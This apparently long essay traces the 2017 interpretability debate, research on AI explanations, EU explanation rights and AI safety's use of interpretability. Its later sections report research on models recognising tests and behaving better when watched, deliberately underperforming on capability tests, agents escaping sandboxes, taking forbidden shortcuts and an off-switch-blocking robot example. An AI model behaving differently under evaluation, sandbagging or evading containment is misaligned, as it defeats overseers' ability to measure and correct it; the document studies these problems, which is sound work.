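*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that, among people making decisions with an AI system that explained itself, those who rated the explanations as useful were more willing to accept correct advice but worse at holding on to their own correct answers. The two effects cancelled out. These are correlations between participants, so the ratings may not have caused the behaviour. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier study of language models in which explanations raised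 people's trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Links to sources instead encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. Readers can use a link to check a claim, whereas an explanation may only make the claim sound plausible.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with an AI's help, and found that all three kinds of explanation made them more accurate. The paper judges an explanation by how much it improves people's accuracy, which gives it the sort of definite purpose Lipton had asked for. It also estimates that people could gain roughly 10 per cent in that task, and 15 per cent in a second one about the tone of reviews, if they made full use of the information.

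Averages over many experiments are less clear. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which draws on newer and almost entirely different studies, also found that AI improved human performance but that the pair did not outdo the better partner. In these studies, though, people gained more when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't indicate its size, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The newer result is a reason to think explanations can help, but not that they usually make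 people better at spotting the AI's errors.

Shen concludes that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people come to trust a system by seeing how it behaves. He wants developers to issue certificates of a model's behaviour that users can understand, and to aim for trust that matches the model's reliability rather than as much trust as possible. His position resembles LeCun's, but adds that somebody has to tell users what the tests covered. A certificate stating that the X-ray model had never been given images from a portable scanner would have helped the second hospital more than a map of the model's weights.

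### Whether people can explain themselves

Opponents of interpretability often reply that human decision-makers are black boxes too. A loan officer can't describe what her neurons did when she refused an applicant, and the reasons she gives may be false. If the bank accepts her decisions anyway, it seems to apply a double standard when it demands more from a neural network.

Psychologists have good evidence for the premise. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 per cent chose the pair on the far left. Shoppers praised the quality of the pair they had chosen. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them.

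John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) built the philosophical argument on findings of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. People justify an action by referring to their beliefs and aims, as in "I refused because her debts were too high for her income", and nobody asks them for the underlying brain processes. Zerilli and colleagues think a program's decisions need justification at the same level, and that regulators who demand an account of its internal workings are holding it to a standard no human has ever met.

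Lipton had answered a simpler version of the objection at the symposium. He pointed out that every speaker there could explain why they had submitted a paper and how this had led to a trip to California, and that people who claim humans can't explain their actions still ask others for explanations. He accepted that humans lie and give incomplete accounts, but he thought people and linear models are interpretable in nearly opposite ways. A linear model is simple but can't explain how the world works, while a person is hopelessly complicated but can draw on a good deal of knowledge about it.

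Lipton's answer shows that human explanations are worth having, which Zerilli and colleagues don't deny, but it doesn't show that a model should have to explain more than a person does. In *Algorithmic and human decision making: for a double standard of transparency* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that it sometimes should, using automated transport as one of their cases. Saying that "the car believed the road was clear" is little help to engineers trying to prevent another crash, because they need to know what in the software caused the error. The bank also has a practical reason to examine a model more closely than an employee, since a prejudiced officer harms her own applicants and may be overruled by a colleague, while a network with the same prejudice applies it to every applicant.

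In one respect a model is easier to test than a person. The bank can run the same application through the network twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the answers, but it can't make an officer forget the first application before judging the second. Newer systems that explain their answers in words lose some of this advantage if people accept the explanations without checking. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and like the shoppers, they gave reasons that didn't mention what had influenced them. The researchers could demonstrate the cause by reordering the answer options in the samples.

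Maya Krishnan (2020) instead argued in *Against Interpretability* that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. By treating interpretability as the problem, they overlook other solutions. Without interpreting the network, a bank worried about discrimination can examine the training data and compare how often it refuses applicants from each group and how often those it accepts repay.

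Krishnan's argument works well for the bank or a regulator, which have thousands of cases, but the refused applicant has only her own. She can't learn from a table of refusal rates that the bank mistook another woman's missed payments for hers. Krishnan could reply that the applicant needs her file and somebody to hear her complaint. That would be correct in this example, but it would not be enough if the file were accurate and the bank had used it unreasonably.

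### What European law requires

At the time of the debate, the European Union had passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but it would not apply until May 2018. Researchers already cited it as creating a "right to explanation". Lipton remarked that they mostly relied on a single paper, by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues had disputed in 2017 that the regulation contained this right.

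Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a company or authority makes solely by automated means, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and cases where the law permits such decisions. A bank that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding, and this was a large part of the dispute.

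The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the credit agency believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

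These rights apply only to automated decisions. In 2023 the court ruled in a case about the German agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Article 22 therefore still applies to the bank if its loan officer almost always follows the network. If she decides for herself, the applicant's right under the GDPR is much less certain.

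Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases because it applies to decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies only to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness, and not to all of those. A person who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system to explain clearly the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a new law has postponed the high-risk duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could dispute its exact starting date, but applicants can't safely count on it before December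 2027.

Neither law obliges a bank to use an interpretable model or to understand its network's inner calculations. But a general description of the procedure isn't enough under either law, because the bank must tell the applicant what mattered in her own case. The bank can often find this out without examining the network's calculations. Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to do so in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). If the bank lends to anyone the network scores above 0.6, it can alter the refused application until the score passes 0.6, and then tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with €4,000 less debt. Rudin's objection that explanations of black boxes must sometimes be wrong doesn't apply to this kind of statement, because the bank has run the altered application and seen the result.

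The statement can still conceal the reason that matters. Suppose the network lowers the score of everyone from the applicant's district, where most residents belong to one ethnic group. The bank's explanation is true, because she would get the loan if she had €4,000 less debt. But she would also get it with the same debt if she lived in another district, and the bank needn't mention that. The explanation shows her that reducing her debt would help, but gives her no reason to suspect discrimination. To discover it, somebody would have to compare many applicants, as Krishnan recommends, or examine how the model uses addresses.

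## How the debate was received

If Greydanus's estimate of more than 3,000 people at the symposium is roughly right, the known accounts of the debate come from a tiny share of the audience. People who worked on interpretability also had more reason to write about it than people who agreed with LeCun that testing is enough. The accounts show what particular people noticed, but not which side most researchers took.

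### What attendees wrote

Victoria Krakovna, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind and had spoken at the symposium earlier that day, listed the debate among the parts of the conference she had particularly enjoyed. In her report for the Future of Life Institute, she called it "somewhat sloppy but entertaining", without saying what was sloppy. Later in the report, she cited the debate as an example of a field still trying to work out what interpretability is, whether anyone needs it and what kind of understanding is useful. The speakers may therefore have used the term "interpretability" loosely, as Lipton had complained that researchers generally did.

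Marc Garcia, who blogs as datapythonista, works in industry and was at his first academic conference. He noticed people's excitement about the debate and the "celebrities" on stage. He saw the debate as continuing a dispute that Leo Breiman had described in 2001, between statisticians who try to model how the world produced their data and those who care only how well an algorithm predicts. Breiman had urged his colleagues to take prediction more seriously. Garcia saw the same division between deep learning and other methods, and thought deep learning was producing better results.

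Garcia thought the debate had left out research debt, a term Chris Olah and Shan Carter had used earlier that year for the extra work that later researchers face when earlier ones leave ideas badly explained or half understood. He compared it to messy software, which may run well today but is hard to improve. LeCun and Caruana were arguing about whether people can safely use a finished model, while Garcia worried that researchers who didn't understand today's models would struggle to build better ones. He didn't expect trying random changes for small gains in accuracy to produce much better results.

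His prediction has held up poorly. At the same conference, researchers from Google presented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Results have improved enormously since then, while understanding of individual networks has lagged far behind. Garcia could reply that the transformer was the sort of good research he wanted, but its designers justified it mainly by its performance.

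Consultants from GoDataDriven, a Dutch data company now part of Xebia, attended the conference and wrote in *GDD @ NIPS 2017* (2017) that the need for interpretability might still be debated, but that it was an important tool because clients want to know why a model does what it does. They also expected European data protection law to make it more important.

The tools they recommended produce post-hoc explanations. One they singled out uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the things that contributed to it. Suppose the bank's network gives applicants an average score of 0.70. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.55 based on her debts alone, 0.60 based on her missed payments alone, and 0.41 based on both. Her debts lower the score by 0.15 if they are counted first and by 0.19 if they are counted after the missed payments, so their Shapley value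 is the average, −0.17. The missed payments get −0.12, and the two values add up to the whole drop of 0.29 from 0.70 to 0.41. LeCun could have accepted such a tool without changing his position, since a company can use it to satisfy a curious client and still rely on testing to decide whether to use the model.

### A remark without its context

The longest reaction came from the statistician who objected in January 2018 to LeCun's account of clinical trials. He hadn't attended the debate, which he believed nobody had recorded, and had read only the Twitter summary. He also thought that anyone who can't interpret a model can't check whether its predictions make sense. But he attributed this view to his own field, where getting new data requires a great deal of scientific effort or human suffering, just as he attributed LeCun's preference for prediction to LeCun's field. He saw no reason to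 want interpretability for a problem like Go, where a program can easily generate endless data.

This is a sensible way to divide the cases, but it needs an amendment. Hospital records of pneumonia patients were fairly easy to get, and the network would have learned the same thing about asthma from a million more of them. Data on asthmatics whom doctors had sent home would have been harder to get. The division should therefore depend on how hard it is to get data from the conditions in which people will use the model. Such data can be very hard to get even when a hospital has more records than it can store.

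He also criticized the debate for not discussing how much different mistakes cost. Suppose a bank loses €10,000 when it lends to someone who defaults and €500 when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Two models each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 applications. One accepts 80 people who default and refuses 20 good applicants, which costs €810,000. The other accepts 20 who default and refuses 80 good applicants, which costs €240,000. Both models have the same accuracy, so a bank that preferred good predictions to interpretable ones would still have to decide what it meant by good. A test score can include these costs, so the criticism applies more to careless testing than to LeCun's position.

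He was angriest that all four debaters were men. He thought the organisers could have rerun the debate without any men and had just as good a discussion. Jenn Wortman Vaughan had spoken at the symposium that day, which supports his view. He also admitted that he had just found himself in an all-male session at another conference. One of that session's organisers replied that they had invited as many women as men, but the women already had places in other sessions.

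Readers' comments on the post mostly took up the remark about trials, which LeCun had qualified on stage. One reader defended the cruder version, saying that approved drugs do kill people, and blamed the industry, its regulator and doctors. Another pointed out that trials can be very risky for sick patients, and that nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. Only the commenter who corrected the summary of LeCun's remark explained what he and Caruana had disagreed about, adding that Twitter was dangerous.

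The statistician had warned that the summary might lack context and had told people to read the whole thread, but the thread lacked LeCun's caveats too. Only a few people took part in the exchange, so it can't show how widely the remark spread.

### Overshadowed by alchemy

Rahimi's speech attracted much more attention than the debate. Xebia called it probably the most talked-about session of the conference. RBC Borealis (2017), a report from the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, highlighted his speech and Kate Crawford's keynote on bias but didn't mention the debate. It still concluded that people need to understand deep learning better before using it on a large scale, which was close to what Caruana had argued in Long Beach.

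David Bau's essay *In Code We Trust?*, dated 18 December 2017, compared clinical-style testing with understanding, which makes it look like a response to the debate, but he may not have known about the debate when he wrote it. He named only the quarrel between LeCun and Rahimi, which he placed on the sidelines of the conference. He sided with Rahimi for his own reasons, saying that he didn't worship rigorous mathematics and cared more about whether a person could understand the rules governing a program's behaviour.

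Bau also argued from history that people have never been able to test every situation in advance. Instead, they turn what they have learned into laws, ethics and building standards, and apply these when something unexpected happens. He wanted people to be able to do the same with code. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can estimate how it will respond to a heavier lorry than any that has crossed it. However, a rule only helps with a new case if it captures the right cause. The pneumonia rule about asthma was easy to understand, but it would have misled anyone who didn't know how doctors treated asthmatics.

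Very few later papers seem to cite the interpretability debate, but researchers still cite Rahimi's speech. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021) discusses the speech and asks whether benchmark performance is all that matters, or whether researchers should also care about understanding, explanation and causality. It compares the alchemy dispute to an election that may have no persuadable voters left.

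One reason for the difference may be that Rahimi and LeCun both put their arguments in writing, whereas anyone who wants to cite the interpretability debate has to find a video and listen for the right moment. The debate may still have influenced people who didn't cite it, because people can pick up an argument without remembering where they heard it. But later writers who compared AI with drugs may not have got the idea from LeCun, since Scherer had published the comparison six months before the debate.

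### What Caruana and LeCun said later

Caruana held to his view in his 2018 talk, but his objection always depended on the state of research. He wrote in the abstract of his February 2017 talk that researchers had made progress in opening black boxes but still had far to go. Better methods of interpreting networks could therefore meet his objection without requiring him to give up the principle behind it.

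Six years after the debate, LeCun was still comparing AI with drugs that nobody fully understands. In December 2023 he discussed explainability with Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies medical AI, at an event held by Nabla, which sells AI software to doctors. According to Nabla's own summary, *AI in Healthcare* (2023), LeCun said that the answer lay in testing and clinical trials "more than explainability". By then he also stressed that human explanations are "mostly rationalizations", and gave the example of a passenger who trusts a taxi driver's brain without being able to explain it.

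The passenger has little evidence about this particular driver, perhaps only a licence from a short test. That is usually enough because the driver is human, and passengers have a good idea of how people drive and what mistakes they make. A network that passed the same test might fail in ways no human driver would, so engineers would have to test it much more thoroughly. LeCun could agree, since he wants extensive trials anyway, but the comparison makes such trials look less necessary than they are.

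He added that the demand for explanations is mostly about acceptability, and is a social problem more than a technical one. This may be true of people who are reluctant to use AI, but it doesn't address Caruana's concern that doctors might be too willing to use a model with a hidden fault. Topol agreed with LeCun that accuracy and benefit to patients come first. But he complained that there was little solid evidence for many of the algorithms the FDA had cleared, so the trials LeCun's argument relied on had often not taken place.

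By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and was executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he had founded to build a different kind of AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that a trained network can be useful to scientists without explaining anything, if it predicts accurately and runs faster than a simulation built from equations. Astronomers, for example, can train a network on a detailed simulation of a small cube of space, then use it to simulate a region too large for the original method. He also mentioned automatic emergency brakes that use neural networks, which he credited with cutting frontal collisions by 40 per cent. Drivers benefit from these brakes without knowing how the network recognises a car ahead.

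LeCun was much less satisfied with language models. He told Manyika that companies can train them on common questions, but people will always ask many unusual ones, and a system that seems very clever may fail on a basic question because of how someone phrased it. A test made up of common questions would miss those failures, so he was describing a weakness of testing that Caruana's side could have used against him in 2017.

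LeCun went further in an interview a few months later. According to *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Chinese paraphrase of the interview on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, he said that language models are inherently unsafe and can't be made reliable. In his view, the extra training companies use to make them behave well only lowers the chance of a dangerous output, and an unfamiliar input can always produce one.

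LeCun's alternative is a system that plans. Before a household robot fetches a pan of hot water, it would simulate several ways of carrying the pan using a world model, a network trained to predict the results of actions. It would discard every plan predicted to break a safety rule, such as keeping hot water away from children, and choose the remaining plan that best achieved its goal. LeCun admitted that engineers might specify the goal badly, or that the world model might predict wrongly. But he said people could debug and verify such failures, which the site contrasted with the black-box errors of language models.

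This is closer to Caruana's position than anything LeCun is known to have said in the debate. Engineers could read the safety rules, compare the predictions with what happened, and find out which part had failed. Simard wanted to divide systems into parts for much the same reason. But the world model would be a trained network, and the rules would apply only to the consequences it predicted. If someone trained it on the old pneumonia records, which include nobody treated at home, its predictions for asthmatics treated at home would be guesses, and the planner could send them home without breaking any rule.

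LeCun has therefore changed his view of which systems people can rely on more than his view of how people should decide whether to rely on them. In 2017 he was defending neural networks in general, before today's language models existed. He proposes to fix their failures with a different design rather than by having people read the networks. He remains relaxed about the larger dangers. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for Fortune in October about his company and recent incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he blamed these incidents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments meant to keep software away from outside systems.

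If he is right about the cause, engineers can build better sandboxes without finding out why the agents tried to get out. That may be enough during a test. But a company that puts an agent to work has to give it access to real files and accounts, so it can't keep the agent in a sealed environment.

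## What AI safety researchers took up and what they dropped

Krakovna's report for the Future of Life Institute is the only known document that directly connects the debate with AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. She gave her own talk a few hours before LeCun and Caruana spoke, so her talk wasn't a reply to them. Later safety researchers gave reasons for interpretability that often resemble the 2017 arguments, but none of these researchers is known to have taken a reason from the debate.

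NeurIPS listed "safe AI" among the symposium's subjects in its abstract. According to the conference listing *Invited talk 6* (Amodei, 2017), Dario Amodei, who later became head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at a separate workshop at the same conference, on interpretable machine learning in safety-critical environments. The listing doesn't show whether he heard the debate.

### Krakovna's talk

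Krakovna asked which kinds of interpretability would help with safety problems. One of her examples concerned the off-switch of an agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Suppose engineers reward a cleaning robot for every room it cleans. The robot earns nothing while it is switched off, so training could teach it to keep people away from the switch. Testing the robot in a building where it can't reach the switch wouldn't reveal this, because a robot that would block the switch behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to it there. Krakovna suggested looking inside the agent for a pattern that represents the off-switch and checking whether the agent uses that pattern in its decisions.

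She also wanted to find representations of irreversible states, such as "broken" or "stuck", because these would help engineers stop an agent from doing permanent damage while it explores. But most research on the insides of networks at the time produced pictures, and irreversibility is much harder to draw than what a network responds to in a dog's face.

Krakovna's report also described a way to handle such gaps without looking inside the agent. An agent trained where there is no lava would behave the same in training whether it aimed to avoid lava, ignore it or seek it out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that the agent treat all three aims as equally likely to be what its designers wanted, and act cautiously. Krakovna warned that such an agent might avoid everything new, including gold.

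She proposed that safety researchers define interpretability as the kind of understanding that helps to ensure a system is safe. This gives the word a purpose, which Lipton had said it lacked. The definition excludes a technique that produces attractive pictures but never helps anyone find or prevent a fault. A tool that reliably detected one dangerous tendency would count even if the rest of the network stayed opaque, though Rudin demands far more. The definition doesn't help the refused loan applicant, since a bank could make its network safe without telling her why it refused her.

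### Olah's reasons

Two years later, Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) gave a fuller list of four reasons, in Olah's order of importance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.) Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI and was a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the internal computations of trained neural networks. He commented that the account was "pretty accurate".

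The first was auditing, in which researchers can examine what a model has learned before a company releases it, and start again if they find something dangerous. Caruana's team had rejected a network for much the same reason, but they became suspicious only because a second model happened to contain the asthma rule. Olah wanted methods that didn't depend on luck. His team practised with an auditing game, in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Because somebody knows the right answer, researchers can use the game to measure how well auditing works, which they couldn't do with the pneumonia case. Hubinger added that an audit might fail if the model was actively trying to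 deceive the tools.

Olah's second reason was deliberate design. He compared machine learning to building bridges by piling up wood, and thought that people who had once seen an engineer calculate a bridge's strength would notice when nobody had done so. Simard had made a similar argument for building models from parts that a teacher can test separately. Rahimi's complaint about alchemy is also similar, though Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, distinguished understanding one trained model from understanding why a training method works. He thought the first was very useful for safety and the second mostly made AI more capable.

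Olah admitted that deliberate design was losing to trial and error. His colleagues had found a group of units that detect curved surfaces and concluded that adding more units there might help, while someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got a much better network. This fits LeCun's point that telescopes and steam engines were built before the theory that explained them.

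The third reason was to reward a model for how it reaches an answer, as a teacher gives marks for a student's working. Caruana's doctors had wanted something similar when they corrected a term in an additive model, but they could see everything the correction did. Olah and his co-authors had already noted a risk in his version, which is that training might teach a network to look right in the researchers' display when it isn't.

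Olah's last reason was that people could train a network on data and then read what it had learned, instead of letting it act. He called this a microscope. The symposium's organisers had hoped to learn about the causes of crime this way. Olah thought microscopes would probably lose out to agents. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan pointed out that Go players had learned a great deal from watching strong programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from examining their insides.

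### Amodei's essay and the 2026 report

Auditing was still the main reason for interpretability in Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025. He wanted a check, like a brain scan, that would be highly likely to find a model's tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to users who try to get around its restrictions. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027, but Amodei expected the full scan to take five to ten years and feared that very powerful AI would arrive first.

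Some of his other reasons had already come up in 2017. He wrote that companies don't use AI in many high-stakes settings because a few mistakes could do great harm and nobody can set limits on them. The organisers had written something similar about self-driving cars. He also hoped that people could learn biology from networks that predict it well.

One of Amodei's arguments appears in none of the written accounts of the debate. Engineers can look for deceit by talking to a model and watching what it does, but a deceitful model would make this evidence unreliable. He compared the method to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may teach the questioner something but is plainly unreliable. The pneumonia network, by contrast, did not hide what it had learned.

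Amodei therefore wanted interpretability to serve as an independent check, like data held back from training. He recommended that companies be very hesitant to train their released models on the output of interpretability tools, because a model could then learn to satisfy the tools. He also advised against using the check too often to guide changes in one model's training. The bank has the same problem if it uses its test loans to choose among networks. Amodei's advice conflicts with Olah's third reason, at least for models that people will use.

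By 2026 worries about testing had become more specific. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, in which the company wrote that its models sometimes recognise tests and change their behaviour, and may do so more consistently than researchers believe. It added that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities so that Anthropic underestimates its abilities. If so, both good and bad results would be hard to interpret.

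### What fell away

Safety researchers mostly stopped mentioning whether ordinary users trust a model. Olah and Amodei write instead about the judgement of researchers who decide whether a model is fit to release. The harm Olah and Amodei fear might fall on people who never used the model, and users' trust in it does not protect those people.

Safety researchers also dropped the argument that people affected by a decision are owed reasons for it. *The Role of Explanation in Holding AIs Accountable* (Doshi-Velez, 2017), presented at the workshop where Amodei spoke, treated explanation as a way to hold AI systems legally accountable. In 2025, Amodei mentioned that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, but he described this as an obstacle to selling AI and suggested that Anthropic could gain an advantage by overcoming it. Lawyers and courts continued to use the older argument,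 which concerns decisions already made about particular people, while safety researchers want to rule out actions that a model hasn't yet taken.

Safety researchers dropped inherently interpretable models for the more practical reason that nobody knew how to build one that could compete with the best networks at language. *Alignment Newsletter 29* summarises an essay in which Vincent Vanhoucke argued that tasks such as perception are too complex to explain easily, and that a network designed to be interpretable would perform worse at them. He thought people would have to settle for explanations added afterwards, like the ones humans give for their own decisions.

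Olah agreed that the competition was hard, but he was more hopeful about understanding ordinary networks. Hubinger reports Olah's view that very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for clear concepts, and stronger ones become clearer again. For example, a better image network had been easier to understand than an older one. Olah expected models to keep getting clearer until about human level, after which their concepts would become alien to people. If he was right, researchers didn't need to keep models simple. Filan found the evidence weak, because a concept that looks familiar from outside may be hard to trace through the network's weights.

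Olah and his colleagues in effect accepted Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation, but they tried to explain the black box exactly instead of giving it up. Gabriel Goh, one of those colleagues, wrote under the same post that their team had no interest in readable approximations of a network. They wanted a readable version that could replace the original without any loss of accuracy.

### When a model recognises the test

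The new argument concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to assume, that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it sees no sign of a test, and never when it recognises one. It recognises 90 per cent of tests. In 1,000 tests it will fail to recognise about 100 and misbehave in 5 of those, so the testers observe a rate of 0.5 per cent. In 1,000 cases of real use, it will misbehave about 50 times. In general,

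observed rate = r × q + (1 − r) × p

where r is the share of tests the model recognises, q is how often it misbehaves in those, and p is how often it misbehaves in the others. Here r is 0.9, q is 0 and p is 0.05.

More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.5 per cent more precisely. If the model recognised 99 per cent of tests, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of completing 1,000 tests without misbehaving. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent, about a seventeenth of the true rate in use.

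The testers could correct for this if they knew r and q. With r at 0.9 and q at 0, they would divide 0.5 per cent by 0.1 and get the correct rate, 5 per cent. But if they believed that the model recognised only half the tests, they would get 1 per cent. They also need to know q because, if the model mistakes a tenth of real cases for tests, it will misbehave in only 4.5 per cent of real cases.

The hospital could test its portable X-rays separately, but testers can't observe how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. They can only try to remove the signs that might let the model recognise a test.

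If models behave the same whether or not they recognise a test (q = p), the observed rate is correct however often they recognise tests (r). Researchers therefore need to know both how often models recognise tests and how much recognition changes their behaviour.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a September 2025 document describing how the company tested the model, reports both kinds of evidence. In one set of tests, a second AI system invented situations and acted them out with Sonnet 4.5. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused to go along or remarked that it might be facing a test or a trick. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found such remarks in 16.6 per cent of its own scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. Yet when the institute asked Sonnet 4.5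 directly to distinguish tests from real use, the model did about as well as earlier ones. The higher rate of remarks may come more from a readiness to mention suspicions than from a better ability to recognise tests.

Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found that the model clearly referred to being tested 58 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. The model never used strategic deception in Apollo's tasks, while other models did so up to 12 per cent of the time. In some cases it was more honest when its written reasoning mentioned a test, and Apollo said it couldn't rule out that this partly explained the absence of strategic deception.

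Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell from that correlation whether recognition caused the honesty, so they intervened inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose ten features connected with ideas such as fiction or suspicious content, and found four more patterns by comparing the network's activity on descriptions of tests with its activity on descriptions of real situations. They then suppressed each of the 14 in turn while the model worked through 100 invented scenarios in which it could do wrong.

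Without any intervention, Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in over 80 per cent of these scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the patterns made it remark on this less often. Suppressing some also led to misbehaviour, usually in 5 per cent of scenarios or fewer and at most in 8 or 9 per cent. That maximum is the highest of 14 results, so it is probably partly luck, but the model never misbehaved when the researchers suppressed ten random features instead. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the scenarios without any intervention.

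The effect varied with the type of test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways.

The researchers gave three reasons for caution. A suppressed pattern might represent ethical behaviour as well as testing, although nothing in the patterns' descriptions suggested this. The intervention might also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which was unusual even for a misbehaving model. Finally, the result could occur without deliberate deception, because signs of a test might simply make the model more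 likely to apply its ethical principles.

Researchers elsewhere have confirmed that networks contain such information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity, and found that they could detect whether a model was being tested. The probes' results agreed only partly with what the models wrote, so estimating r by counting remarks may give a badly wrong figure. In the family of models whose training the researchers could follow, the information was present before the model was trained to act as an assistant. It grew stronger in the next stage of training and then stayed about the same.

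Evaluation awareness has also spread. Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

Researchers agree much less about how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier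 studies with opposite results. In one, models tended to hide unsafe behaviour during tests, but in another they were more deceptive in test-like conversations than in natural ones.

In November 2026, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* discussed the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of its audits, and a judge then rated the evidence. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the ratings indicated that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and had let this affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complained that Anthropic didn't report which way the choices had changed or by how much. A model that recognises a test might behave better, or it might only point out that the scenario is artificial, and the 43 per cent could include both.

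A small experiment on Fable 5.2, released alongside Mythos 5.2, does indicate the direction of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task it could finish by taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when it was first told that the task was part of a test of behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The figures come from a single task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative. But the experiment changed only one thing, whereas most of the evidence compares situations that differ in several ways.

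OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

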